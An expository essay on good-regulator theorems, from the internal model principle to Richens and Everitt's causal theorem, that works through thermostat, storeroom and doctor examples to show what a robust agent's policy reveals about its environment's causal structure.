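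Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that a controller needs an internal model for a large class of systems, and they returned to the subject in *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976). Their theorem assumes that the controlled system and the source of the disturbances both follow fixed linear rules with finitely many variables. The controller must keep the loop stable and bring the error to zero, even after small changes in the system's parameters. Any controller that does this receives feedback about the regulated variable and contains a model of the dynamics of the outside signals, duplicated where several variables need regulating. Ruffini notes that no complete equivalent with the same guarantees exists for nonlinear systems.

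The requirement to survive small changes excludes trivial regulators. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* explains that some such condition is unavoidable, because a system whose output is zero for every input contains nothing that could generate the inputs. The disconnected dial, which the best regulator ignores, is a similar case. The dial stays still only while it is completely disconnected, and a regulator with a constant action would fail if a slight change let some of the disturbance through.

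*Regulation without calibration* (2025) describes integral control as the basis of most industrial controllers and cites ample evidence for its role in living things, but it describes an exact internal replica of more complicated outside signals as unrealistic in practice. Integral controllers also have physical limits. *A biology-inspired approach to the positive integral control of positive systems* (2019) studies systems whose quantities can't be negative, where a controller can cancel only those constant disturbances that don't require a negative input. For the same reason, our radiator can't cool a room that is already at 25 degrees.

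The integral controller models less of the system than Conant and Ashby's title suggests. It contains the rule that the disturbance is constant, and its setting reflects how large the disturbance is. But it contains no value for how strongly the radiator heats the room, and it works for a wide range of values. An ordinary thermostat falls outside the theorem because it lets the temperature drift up and down within a band, so its error never settles at zero.

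### The general version and the rock on the beach

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version that doesn't require linearity. It divides the world into a controller, a plant (the thing it controls) and an *exosystem*, the outside source of signals. It makes four assumptions:

- *Internal stability*: wherever the whole system starts, it ends up in a pattern of behaviour that the exosystem's state determines.
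- *Perfect regulation*: the error is zero throughout that pattern.
- *Error feedback*: while the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present one.
- *Detectability*: different states of the exosystem eventually show up as different states of the controller.

The conclusion is that, once regulation is perfect, each exosystem state goes with its own controller state, and the two change in step.

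*The Internal Model Principle*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a short proof. If two different outside states went with the same controller state, the controller would develop identically in both cases for ever, because the error is zero. But detectability requires the controller's behaviour to differ at some point, so the two outside states can't share a controller state. Wonham compares the controller to the Mississippi pilot who taught Mark Twain to steer by the shape of the river in his head rather than the one he could see.

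Two critics have shown how little this version requires. Thobani considers a bicycle on bumpy ground that gradually becomes level. The length of its suspension spring corresponds exactly to the height of the ground, and with suitable definitions the bicycle meets all four conditions. But the spring doesn't predict anything, and its length matches the ground's height only because the ground is pushing on it.

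Thobani argues that it is not enough to require a model to keep working when nothing outside is pushing on it. The example is a radioactive rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, beyond the reach of later waves. If it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. The rock's decay acts as a clock, so its position and radioactivity together determine whether the wave at any later time is high or low. If we group the rock's states in the right way, they match the waves one to one, although the rock controls nothing.

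*Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* makes the same point with two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Each is a model of the other by this definition, but moving the hands of one has no effect on the other. The post also objects that the controller has to model only the good states, although an agent steering towards them needs to understand the bad ones too. It also argues that a controller running on its own could not keep up with a world that contains any randomness.

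These objections weaken the general version more than they weaken the linear theorem. The rock receives no feedback and corrects no error, so it could not meet Francis and Wonham's conditions. The integral controller, however, uses its stored setting to determine how much heat to supply. Thobani suggests that a genuine model should make predictions that an agent can use to succeed at a task. The integral controller arguably passes this test, if "the disturbance will stay as it is" counts as a prediction.

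### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues instead keep the definition of regulation as weak as they can and change what it means to have a model, so that the conclusion covers every good regulator.

The agent and its environment are represented as two machines that run in steps. The agent is a *Moore machine*, meaning that its internal state determines its action, and that state and a sensor reading together determine its next state. The environment is a *Mealy machine*, meaning that its current state and the agent's action together determine both its next state and the sensor reading. Coupled together, the machines form one system whose state is the pair of the agent's state and the environment's state.

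The *good set* contains the pairs that count as success. It can restrict the environment, as when a heater keeps a room warm, or the agent, as when an animal keeps its own body warm. A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. The agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

A simple heater illustrates the role of beliefs. Its two states are "heat", which raises the room's temperature by one degree per step, and "rest", which lets it fall by one degree. After each step, a sensor reads "warm" if the room is at 20 degrees or more and "cool" otherwise. The heater rests after a "warm" reading and heats after a "cool" one. It succeeds if the room stays between 19 and 21 degrees.

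The largest regulating set pairs "heat" with 19 and 20 degrees, and "rest" with 20 and 21. An observer can now treat each heater state as a belief that the temperature is one of the two paired with it.

| Heater's state | Attributed belief | Sensor reading | What the reading leaves possible | Next state | Next belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 19 or 20 | Warm | 20 or 21 | Rest | 20 or 21 |
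| Rest | 20 or 21 | Warm | 20 | Rest | 20 or 21 |
| Rest | 20 or 21 | Cool | 19 | Heat | 19 or 20 |

In each row, the next belief includes everything that the previous belief, the action and the reading leave possible. Virgo and colleagues call beliefs that follow this rule *consistent*. In the last two rows, the heater's attributed belief is vaguer than that of a perfect reasoner, who would know the exact temperature, but it is still consistent because the rule allows an agent to forget.

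Their theorem states that an agent is a good regulator of an environment, with a given good set and regulating set, if and only if the beliefs defined in this way update consistently, always imply that the goal is currently met, and are free of contradiction in at least one of the agent's states. The proof is short because the sets and the beliefs contain the same information. The system never leaves the regulating set exactly when the beliefs update consistently, and the regulating set lies inside the good set exactly when the agent always believes that the goal is met.

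The theorem doesn't require the agent to see the whole environment or to run on its own when the error is zero. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), by the same four researchers, needed stronger assumptions of this kind, and its attributed model covers the environment, the plant and the controller together. The newer proof does assume that both machines are deterministic, and it represents beliefs as sets of possibilities without probabilities.

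The result is an as-if model, and Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that it depends partly on the observer. The heater has another regulating set, which pairs "heat" only with 19 degrees and "rest" only with 20. An observer who chose this set would say that the heater always knows the exact temperature. We also have to know how the room behaves before we can find a regulating set, so we can't use the attributed beliefs to discover how the room works.

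The beliefs may also be trivial. A doorstop has one state, and its only action is to do nothing. If the door stays open, the doorstop is a good regulator, and the theorem lets us attribute to it the belief that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. This belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change as the detective examined clues and eliminated suspects.

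Virgo and colleagues use this account to deal with apparent counterexamples from artificial life. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles with sensors wired directly to their motors. If each of two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side, the vehicle turns towards a lamp, although nothing in it seems to represent the lamp. Randall Beer studied simulated agents with small evolved neural networks, which also performed their tasks without any obvious model. For Virgo and colleagues, any of these that regulates successfully has a model, though possibly a very simple one. The vehicle keeps no record beyond its latest sensor readings, so an observer can attribute to it only beliefs that depend on those readings, such as the belief that the lamp is somewhere to the left.

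The reply removes the contradiction by making the claim much weaker. Artificial life researchers who say their creatures have no model usually mean no internal part stands in for the world, and the theorem gives them no reason to think otherwise. Virgo and colleagues also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion about designers, because someone who needs a doorstop can make one without building a model first.

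### Shared information

Ruffini measures how much of a model a regulator has, instead of looking for a matching structure. The *algorithmic complexity* of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million random binary digits have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the string can print them.

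Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as deterministic programs that interact for a fixed number of steps while the world outputs a string. The regulator is good if this string is simpler with the regulator than without it, and the gap Δ is the difference in complexity. The regulator contains a model of the world, in Ruffini's sense, if knowing the regulator's program shortens the description of the world's program. The number of bits saved, M, is the information the two programs share.

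The main theorem assumes that shorter programs are more probable, with each extra bit halving the probability. Suppose we see the regulated output and know how complex the output would have been otherwise. The probability that a particular world and regulator produced it is then at most

C × 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof uses the fact that a world's program can't be much simpler than its unregulated output, since running the program alone produces that output. Complex worlds are improbable in advance, and the bound is looser when the world and the regulator have more in common.

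Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes a small amount of shared information exponentially unlikely. This doesn't follow, because the theorem bounds the probability of each pair of programs separately, and many improbable pairs can be probable together. For example, suppose a machine prints a million random bits unless someone presses its stop button, which makes it print zeros instead. A regulator that always presses the button creates a gap of about a million bits, but its program is only a few bits long, so it can share only a few bits of information with the machine. There is one such machine for every random string, so together they are not improbable. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a regulator that knows more about the machine, since any pair that includes such a complex machine is at least as improbable as the machine itself.

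Some regulators do need a lot of information about their world. Suppose a device has to cancel each random digit by producing the matching digit at the same moment, without seeing any digits in advance. It would need to store the whole string or have some way of generating it. This device and the button-presser can both turn equally complex disturbances into the same million zeros. They differ in the actions available to them, which the complexity of the output doesn't measure.

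## What does the causal good regulator theorem prove?

Francis and Wonham obtained a stronger conclusion than Conant and Ashby by requiring a controller to keep working after small changes to its equipment. Richens and Everitt require an agent to do well after a much wider range of changes, including ones that cut the connection between two parts of the environment. They prove that we can compute from such an agent's policy what influences what in its environment, and how strongly.

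Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines wiring an ordinary thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat would fail, because it would turn on the air conditioner whenever the temperature dropped and make the room colder. To succeed with either device, an agent would have to respond to the difference between them.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second, and its arrows never form a loop. A causal model combines the graph with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any combination of values.

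For example, let X record whether a storeroom's window is shut (0) or open (1), and Y whether the storeroom is warm (0) or cold (1). Suppose that long records give these proportions:

| | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Window shut | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Window open | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Two causal models fit the records equally well. In one, the window influences the room, which is warm with probability 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 when the window is shut and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 when it is open. In the other, the room influences the window, because people who find the room cold open the window to let in warmer air. More observations would never show which model is correct, because both predict the same four probabilities.

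An *intervention* changes how one variable gets its value without changing how the others get theirs. Suppose someone screws the window shut. If the window influences the room, the room is now warm with probability 0.7. If the room influences the window, screwing the window shut doesn't affect the room, which is still warm with probability 0.45. The two models give the same probabilities for everything we might observe in the undisturbed storeroom, but different probabilities for what happens when someone interferes with it.

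Richens and Everitt represent a domain shift as an intervention. Their conference slides give the example of an AI medical assistant that learns from the records of people who take painkillers when they feel ill. A new user takes painkillers every day because a doctor has prescribed them for recurring headaches. For this user, taking a painkiller is not a sign of feeling ill, so an assistant that relies on the correlation in those records may give bad advice.

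The theorem uses only *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with some function of that value alone. The function can be constant, as when someone screws the window shut, or it can shift a value, for example by adding two degrees to a temperature, or swap two values. An intervention that made the window depend on the room would create a loop if the room already depended on the window. We would therefore need to know the graph to tell whether such an intervention was possible, but the graph is what we want to find out.

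A variable with two values has only four local interventions: leaving it alone, swapping the values, setting it to 0, or setting it to 1. A *mixture* of local interventions applies one of several at random, with stated probabilities. There are infinitely many mixtures, though, because these probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1.

### A decision with one utility

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) defines a *causal influence diagram* as a causal graph that includes decision variables, which describe what the agent does, and utility variables, which describe what it wants. Richens and Everitt's diagrams have one of each. Arrows into the decision come from the variables that the agent observes, and arrows into the utility come from the variables that determine how well the agent does.

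In the storeroom example, a caretaker in another building guesses whether the room is warm or cold, with utility 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The caretaker cannot see the window or the room but is always told which intervention or mixture of interventions is in force. For a mixture, the caretaker is told the probability of each intervention but not which one was drawn.

Richens and Everitt make two assumptions about the decision problem. The first is that the decision doesn't affect any variable that affects the utility, which holds here because guessing "warm" doesn't warm the room. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) later dropped this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. The second is that no single policy is best for every probability distribution over the environment's variables. This excludes the disconnected dial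 and Thobani's golfer, because one fixed action always works in both cases.

The agent's full policy therefore takes two inputs, the intervention and whatever the agent observes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes the proof method as querying this policy at different inputs and inferring the model from its outputs.

Richens and Everitt argue that telling the agent about the intervention strengthens their conclusion, even though it may seem to make the test too easy. An agent that can do well without the information could also do well with it, by ignoring it. So whatever an agent needs to know to handle changes it is told about, it also needs to know to handle changes it isn't told about.

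### The three theorems

Richens and Everitt prove the following for almost all decision problems that meet their assumptions:

- *Theorem 1*: if we know the optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions, we can work out the causal graph, and all its probabilities, for every variable that influences the utility directly or indirectly.
- *Theorem 2*: if we know only policies whose regret is at most δ in every one of these cases, we can work out an approximate causal model. The largest possible error in its probabilities is zero when δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

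Theorem 3 goes in the other direction. A correct causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find an optimal policy after any intervention and for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret of the resulting policy grows in proportion to the error.

"Almost all" here means that if we chose the environment's probabilities and utilities at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of getting an exception would be zero. Exceptions do exist, such as when one variable affects only how widely another varies, in a problem where only the average matters. No decision would then reveal the first variable's influence.

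The theorems also assume that whoever works out the causal model from the agent's policy knows the utility function and the list of variables. They don't assume anything about how the agent arrived at that policy. Earlier work on the causal knowledge needed to adapt to a new domain supposed that all background assumptions were facts about a causal graph. Richens and Everitt point out that machine-learning systems rely on many other kinds of assumption, which might have been enough without any causal knowledge. Starting from the agent's policy avoids deciding in advance whether they are enough.

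The paper's example of such an agent is a doctor who moves to a new ward, where the patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor has to judge which patients are most at risk and can't experiment on them first. According to Theorem 2, a doctor who could do this well after every such change would have to know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases and symptoms affect one another.

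Richens and Everitt call their result a more precise, causal good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby's theorem covered only some optimal regulators, and a regulator that always takes the same action could satisfy it. The new theorem covers every agent that meets the regret bound, optimal or not, and shows that a model of the environment can be recovered from the agent.

### Finding a probability from a change of decision

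An observer learns very little from a single guess. Suppose the window does influence the room, and someone screws it shut. An optimal caretaker guesses "warm", because the room is warm with probability 0.7. But an observer who doesn't know this probability learns only that it is at least a half.

To find the exact figure, the observer mixes this intervention with another that would make the caretaker guess differently. In both, the window is screwed shut. With probability q, nothing else is done. Otherwise, someone also chills the room, so it is certainly cold. Under this mixture, the room is warm with probability 0.7q.

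| q | Chance that the room is warm | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cold |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | Cold |
| 0.714 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | Warm |
| 1 | 0.7 | Warm |

Guessing "warm" has an expected utility of 0.7q, and guessing "cold" has an expected utility of 1 − 0.7q. The two are equal when 1.4q = 1, so the optimal guess switches from "cold" to "warm" at q = 1/1.4, or about 0.714. An observer who sees the guess switch at q can infer that the room is warm with probability 1/(2q) when the window is shut and nobody touches the room. Here, 1/(2 × 0.714) is about 0.7. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) work through a similar case in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* and find the same switch, at 5/7.

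Now suppose that someone fixes the window open, which makes the room warm with probability 0.2. The caretaker guesses "cold", and chilling the room would never change that guess, so the observer has to mix this intervention with one that heats the room enough to make it certainly warm. If the observer uses the open-window intervention with probability q, the room is cold with probability 0.8q, and the guess switches from "warm" to "cold" at q = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The observer can infer that with the window open, the room is cold with probability 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8, and therefore warm with probability 0.2.

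The two recovered probabilities, 0.7 and 0.2, differ, so the window must influence the room. If the room had influenced the window instead, the observer would have found a probability of 0.45 in both cases. The caretaker's guesses therefore reveal the direction of influence, which the observer could not determine from the records of the undisturbed storeroom. If the room did influence the window, however, the theorem would imply nothing more about the window, because the window would not affect the utility.

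Savage used comparisons with coin tosses to identify a belief in a similar way. Here we also know that the caretaker's guesses are optimal, so we can use the switching point to learn about the storeroom itself.

The same method works for other utilities. Let A be the unknown advantage of one decision over another under the intervention we want to learn about. Let B be its advantage under the alternative, which sets every variable to a known value. The observer can calculate B from the utility function. In the mixture, the advantage is

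qA + (1 − q)B.

This is zero at the switching point, so A = −B(1 − q)/q. When the window is shut, the room is certainly cold and guessing "warm" loses a point, so B is −1. A switch at q = 0.714 then gives A = 0.4, which is 0.7 − 0.3.

With more than two decisions available, the agent may switch decisions several times as q increases. But apart from a factor common to all decisions, each one's expected utility is linear in q. A LessWrong post, *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, uses this to show that an optimal agent never returns to a decision it has abandoned. The observer can therefore look for each switch without worrying that the agent will switch back.

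Richens and Everitt find the switching point by drawing values of q at random. In the shut-window case, the proportion of draws in which the caretaker guesses "cold" approaches 0.714. With 1,000 draws, the typical error would be about 0.014. If the agent is optimal, repeatedly halving the interval that contains the switching point would be quicker, since ten queries narrow the interval to less than a thousandth. For agents with small regret whose choices involve chance, Levine lists the number of experiments needed as an open problem.

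### When the agent makes mistakes

Real agents are not optimal, but the calculation still gives an approximate answer when their mistakes are small. Suppose the caretaker's regret is never more than 0.05. In the shut-window mixture, guessing "warm" has an advantage of 0.7q − (1 − 0.7q) = 1.4q − 1 over guessing "cold". The caretaker may guess either way when this advantage is between −0.05 and 0.05, so the switch can come anywhere from q = 0.95/1.4 ≈ 0.679 to q = 1.05/1.4 = 0.75. The observer's estimate of the probability therefore lies between 0.667 and 0.737.

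Doubling the regret bound to 0.1 roughly doubles the range, to between 0.636 and 0.778. This is the proportional growth in Theorem 2, and it holds only for small bounds. A caretaker who guessed "cold" in all of these mixtures would have a regret of at most 0.4, because the worst case is q = 1, where that guess scores 0.3 and the best guess scores 0.7. So with a bound of 0.4, the caretaker might never switch.

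The observer can still be certain of every arrow in the approximate graph, although the graph may lack some weak ones. If the guess switches at 0.75, an observer who knows that the bound is 0.05 can infer that the true probability lies between 0.633 and 0.7. Whatever mistakes the caretaker makes within the bound, the range for the shut window never goes below 0.633 and the range for the open window never goes above about 0.276. The ranges can't overlap, so the window must influence the room. But if the room were warm with probability 0.66 when the window was open, the ranges could overlap, and the observer would have to leave the arrow out.

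Theorem 3 is easy to check in this example. Suppose an agent's model gives the probability of a warm room behind a shut window as 0.667 instead of the true 0.7. An agent that acted on this model would switch its guess at q = 0.75. It would guess wrongly only when q was between 0.714 and 0.75, and its regret there would be at most 0.05.

The model also works for jobs the caretaker has never done. Suppose someone wants to know whether to move a plant out of the storeroom after screwing the window shut. Moving it has a penalty of 1, and leaving it in a cold room has a penalty of 4. The room is cold with probability 0.3, so leaving the plant has an expected penalty of 1.2, and moving it is better. The caretaker's guesses contain enough information to make this decision, although guessing the temperature has nothing to do with plants.

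### Working backwards from the utility

Most environments contain variables that affect the utility only through several others. The full proof starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and moves back one step at a time, using the probabilities already found to work out the next ones.

Suppose a cleaner sometimes visits the building and may open the window. The observer already knows that the room is warm with probability 0.7 when the window is shut and 0.2 when it is open. The next step is to find out how the cleaner affects the window.

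The observer keeps the cleaner away, leaves the window and the room alone, and looks for the switching point in a mixture with chilling the room. Suppose the guess switches at 0.769. The room is then warm with probability 1/(2 × 0.769) = 0.65 when the cleaner stays away. If the window is shut with probability r in this case, the room is warm with probability

0.7r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.5r.

Setting this equal to 0.65 gives r = 0.9. If the observer sends the cleaner in and finds that the room is warm with probability 0.4, the same equation gives r = 0.4. The cleaner therefore influences the window, and the observer has learned how strongly without looking at it.

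The cleaner might also affect the room directly, for example by leaving a door open. To test this, the observer holds the window in one position and compares the probability of a warm room with and without the cleaner. If the two probabilities differ, the cleaner has some effect that doesn't go through the window. The general proof does this for every variable, changing one at a time while holding fixed everything outside the path under study, to see which changes make a difference.

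If a variable has more than two values, the equation has more than one unknown, so a single switching point is not enough to find all the probabilities. The proof solves this with local interventions that merge values. If the window can be shut, ajar or open, for example, one intervention opens it fully whenever it would have been ajar. The window then has only two positions, and the only unknown is the probability that it is shut. Merging other values gives the remaining probabilities.

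Some variables matter only because the agent observes them. Suppose a dial shows the caretaker the reading of a thermometer in the storeroom. The thermometer doesn't affect the room, but it affects the caretaker's guess. To find out how accurate the thermometer is, the observer uses another mixture. With probability q, someone heats the room and leaves the thermometer alone. Otherwise, someone chills the room and jams the thermometer at "warm".

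If a working thermometer reads "warm" in a warm room with probability 0.9, a caretaker who sees "warm" should guess "warm" when 0.9q is greater than 1 − q. The guess switches at q = 1/1.9, or about 0.526, where (1 − q)/q equals that probability of 0.9. In Wald's example, where nobody intervened, an observer could infer only that the sensor was right at least half the time.

Errors build up as the observer works backwards, because each step uses estimates from earlier ones. Richens and Everitt prove that the total error still grows in proportion to the regret bound when the bound is small, but the error can be much larger for some variables than for others. To find r, the observer divided by 0.5, the amount by which the window changes the probability of a warm room, so an error of 0.03 in that probability becomes an error of 0.06 in r. If the window changed the probability by only 0.05, the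 same error would become 0.6, making the estimate of r almost useless.

### A test on 1,000 simulated environments

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 environments, each with two binary hidden variables and one binary decision. For each environment, they randomly chose which hidden variable influenced the other, the probabilities of both, and a utility between 0 and 1 for every combination of the hidden variables and the decision.

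The paper's example is a doctor who decides whether to prescribe pain relief. Two unobservable diseases affect how well it works, and each has a treatment. By curing one disease across a population and watching how the doctor's prescriptions change, an observer could work out how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other.

To simulate an agent with a given regret bound, Richens and Everitt calculated the better decision for each mixture. If the worse decision also satisfied the bound, the agent chose between the two at random. The method then estimated a switching point for each of four interventions, each of which set one hidden variable to one of its values. From these points it worked out the direction of the arrow and the probabilities. A baseline guessed the direction at random and gave each combination of the hidden variables' values a probability of 1/4.

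Richens and Everitt measured regret as a fraction of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any intervention. With a regret bound of 30% of this difference, the method found the correct graph in about 90% of the environments, whereas guessing would succeed in about half. Errors in the graph and the probabilities appeared to grow more slowly than the regret bound. A few estimates fell outside 0 to 1 because the number of draws was limited, and they replaced these results with random guesses.

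The results suggest that even rather careless agents can reveal a lot about their environments, but it probably helped that these agents' mistakes tended to balance out. Suppose the caretaker tossed a coin whenever q was between 0.679 and 0.75. The mistakes on either side of 0.714 would balance, so over many random draws the proportion of "cold" guesses would still approach 0.714 and the estimate would approach 0.7. A caretaker who always guessed "cold" in that range would have the same regret bound, but the observer's estimate would approach 0.667. Agents whose mistakes are all in the same direction could therefore produce larger errors than those in the simulation.

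The simulation also doesn't test whether training produces agents with causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt calculated the agents' decisions from the true environments, so the causal information was already built into those decisions. They tested how well an observer could recover it.

### Why one utility can reveal so much

Researchers usually discover causes by intervening on some variables and measuring the responses of many others. In the theorem's proof, the observer measures only the agent's decision. Even so, optimal policies contain information about all the causal relations among the variables that influence the utility, including unobserved variables. Richens and Everitt say we might expect these policies to contain information about only a few causal relations, because an optimal decision depends only on the expected utility of each option.

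This is possible because the observer can use interventions to hold most of the environment fixed, so that the decision depends on one unknown probability at a time. The policy for the undisturbed storeroom would not be enough. The room there is cold with probability 0.55, so an optimal caretaker always guesses "cold", which reveals nothing about the window. The observer learns from how the guess changes across a great many altered versions of the storeroom.

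The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about causes into three levels: what we would see, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. Questions about which decision is best after an intervention are only a small part of the second level. Theorem 1 shows that, for almost all of the decision problems it covers, the answers to these questions determine the answers to every other second-level question about the variables that influence the utility.

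Nayebi points out that the theorem does not reach the third level. The observer can learn that shutting the window makes the room warm 70% of the time. But if the window was open and the room was cold on a particular night, nobody could tell from the caretaker's policy whether shutting the window would have kept the room warm.

The result requires changes to the environment. Richens and colleagues later proved a theorem about agents with many goals in an unchanging environment, and they note that such agents don't need to know which of two simultaneous variables influences the other. In the storeroom, an agent facing many different bets on the window and the room could do perfectly well with the four proportions in the records, as long as nobody interfered with either.

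The theorem implies that if an agent can do well after every local intervention, its training data and built-in assumptions must together contain enough information to identify the causal graph. When they don't, no learning method can guarantee low regret, however much of the same data it uses. For example, a caretaker who had seen only the storeroom's records could not tell whether screwing the window shut would make the room warm with probability 0.7 or 0.45, and the best guess is different in each case.

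A little data from the altered environment can be enough to show which way a causal arrow points. Richens and Everitt consider a system that learns to predict a label from a feature. The system also sees some unlabeled examples of the feature after someone has intervened on the label. If the feature becomes more or less common, the label must influence it. Similarly, the caretaker could chill the storeroom for a few weeks and count how often people opened the window.

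## How much do the assumptions of the causal theorem demand?

Many doctors could manage a single move to a new ward, like the one in Richens and Everitt's example. But the theorem assumes a doctor who could manage every such move, which no real doctor could, and concludes that this doctor knows how all the relevant diseases and symptoms affect one another.

### Every change to every variable

The theorem requires low regret after every mixture of local interventions on all the variables that influence the utility, including variables the agent can't observe. Each two-valued variable has four local interventions, so a ward described by five such variables has 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of interventions, and a ward described by twenty has about a trillion. Some combinations produce medically bizarre wards, such as one where everyone who would have had a certain disease is free of it and everyone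 else has it. The doctor must also do well without the usual test results, because Richens and Everitt include shifts that hide some or all of the agent's inputs.

We can produce any probability distribution over the variables by setting every variable to a chosen value and mixing such settings in the right proportions. Adapting to these shifts requires no knowledge of the environment, although they sound the most demanding. A doctor who is told what share of the patients has each combination of diseases and symptoms doesn't need to know what causes what. Shifts test the doctor's knowledge when they leave some variables to be determined by their usual causes, as when a treatment cures an infection and the consequences follow.

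The proof uses far fewer shifts than the theorem assumes, but still many. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) set out the proof's procedure as an algorithm in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. To find the direct causes of one variable, the algorithm may have to try every combination of values of the other variables. With twenty other variables of two values each, there are about a million combinations.

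Some changes, such as the arrival of a new disease or an admissions rule that selects certain patients, can't be represented as interventions on the existing variables. Leaving these out doesn't weaken the conclusion, because the theorem doesn't require the agent to cope with them.

### A doctor who can handle only a few wards

Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much. That depends on which shifts the agents can handle.

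Suppose an infection always causes inflammation, and nothing else does. Infected patients suffer heart damage with probability 0.4, and other patients with probability 0.1. A doctor has to decide whether to monitor patients' hearts, which is worthwhile if the risk of damage is above 0.2. Either the inflammation damages the heart, or the infection damages it directly and the inflammation is harmless.

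| Ward | Risk if inflammation does the damage | Risk if infection does it directly | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, untreated | 0.4 | 0.4 | Monitor |
| Infection prevented | 0.1 | 0.1 | Don't monitor |
| Infected, inflammation suppressed | 0.1 | 0.4 | Depends on the cause |

A doctor who works only on the first two wards could manage with the written rule "monitor the infected". An observer could infer from the doctor's decisions that infection raises the risk from below 0.2 to above 0.2, but not by how much or by what route. Only a doctor who would also do well on the third ward needs to know whether the inflammation is harmful.

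### Why weak links drop out

Allowing more regret has a similar effect to allowing fewer shifts. Suppose the storeroom has a small ventilation grille. With the window shut, the room is warm with probability 0.70 if the grille is closed and 0.68 if it is open. A caretaker who doesn't know about the grille always acts as if the probability were 0.70.

In the mixtures with chilling the room, this caretaker switches from "cold" to "warm" at q = 0.714. When the grille is open, the right place to switch is 1/(2 × 0.68), or about 0.735. Between these two points the caretaker guesses wrongly, but the regret is never more than about 0.03. With a regret bound of 0.05, the caretaker passes the test without knowing anything about the grille, so a cleverer method of recovery wouldn't help.

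Strong links can also disappear from the recovered model if they act only through weak ones. The cleaner in the earlier example lowered the chance of a shut window from 0.9 to 0.4. But if the window changed the chance of a warm room by only 0.02, the cleaner would change it by 0.01, and the caretaker could safely ignore both. As the regret bound grows, the model loses the links that matter little to the utility, along with everything that acts only through them.

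### Telling the agent what has changed

Real agents usually have to find out for themselves that something has changed. Richens and Everitt again reply that an agent able to do this could ignore a message about the change. They add that the theorem also covers an agent that infers the change from its observations and acts on its conclusion.

This reasoning is valid, but without the message, no agent could do well after every shift in the theorem. A caretaker who can't see the storeroom, and doesn't know whether someone has heated or chilled it, must guess in the same way in both cases, so the caretaker's regret is at least a half in one of them. Since the theorem includes shifts that hide every input, every agent it covers must get information about the shift from somewhere else. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* addresses the more realistic case in which the agent can rely only on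 its own history.

The message also determines which variables appear in the recovered model. A doctor can act on "we have suppressed the inflammation" only if the doctor already understands what inflammation is. Another observer might describe the same ward in terms of particular proteins or general frailty, and would recover a different graph from the same doctor's decisions. Both graphs could be accurate, even though the doctor might not think about patients in either way. The theorem still holds, but the recovered model shows only what the doctor's decisions imply about variables that somebody else chose.

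Another difficulty is that the agent could acquire its knowledge after the shift, because the theorems specify only the policy it then adopts, not the data it used to find that policy. Richens and Everitt mention a doctor who adapts by trying treatments at random and watching the results. Similarly, we could give the caretaker thousands of practice guesses after every shift and say whether each one was right. The caretaker could begin each practice session knowing nothing about the storeroom and forget everything afterwards. An observer could still recover the causal model from the final guesses, but the information would have come from the practice.

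We can therefore conclude that the agent knew the causal model beforehand only if we assume that it had no practice in the changed environment. Richens and Everitt make this assumption when they argue that agents must have learned causal models. If practice is allowed, the theorem implies only that the combined data from all the environments are enough to identify the model.

### What the observer must know

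To recover the model, an observer needs to know the agent's utility function. Suppose a correct guess of "cold" is worth 2 to the caretaker and a correct guess of "warm" is worth 1, but the observer thinks both are worth 1. With the window shut, the caretaker switches at q = 0.952 instead of 0.714, and the observer wrongly infers a probability of 0.525 that the room is warm. With the window open, the same mistake gives a probability of 1.2 that the room is cold, which is impossible, so the observer at least learns that something is wrong.

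The observer can sometimes discover the utilities first, which makes this assumption less demanding. Suppose someone heats the room with a stated probability p and otherwise chills it, so the temperature no longer depends on anything unknown. The caretaker should switch from "cold" to "warm" when p reaches 2/3, and the observer can infer from this that a correct "cold" is worth twice as much as a correct "warm". This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utilities with lotteries, and it works here because the caretaker is optimal and believes the stated probabilities.

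The list of variables is harder to replace. It has to include every common cause of the variables on it. Richens and Everitt argue that a complete list always exists, on the principle that every statistical association has some causal explanation, but the observer still has to find that list.

Suppose that cold weather makes people shut the window and also cools the room. The room might then be warm 70% of the time when someone screws the window shut regardless of the weather, but only 60% of the time when people shut it themselves. An observer who left out the weather could still recover the first figure, but the recovered model would wrongly give 70% for the second case too.

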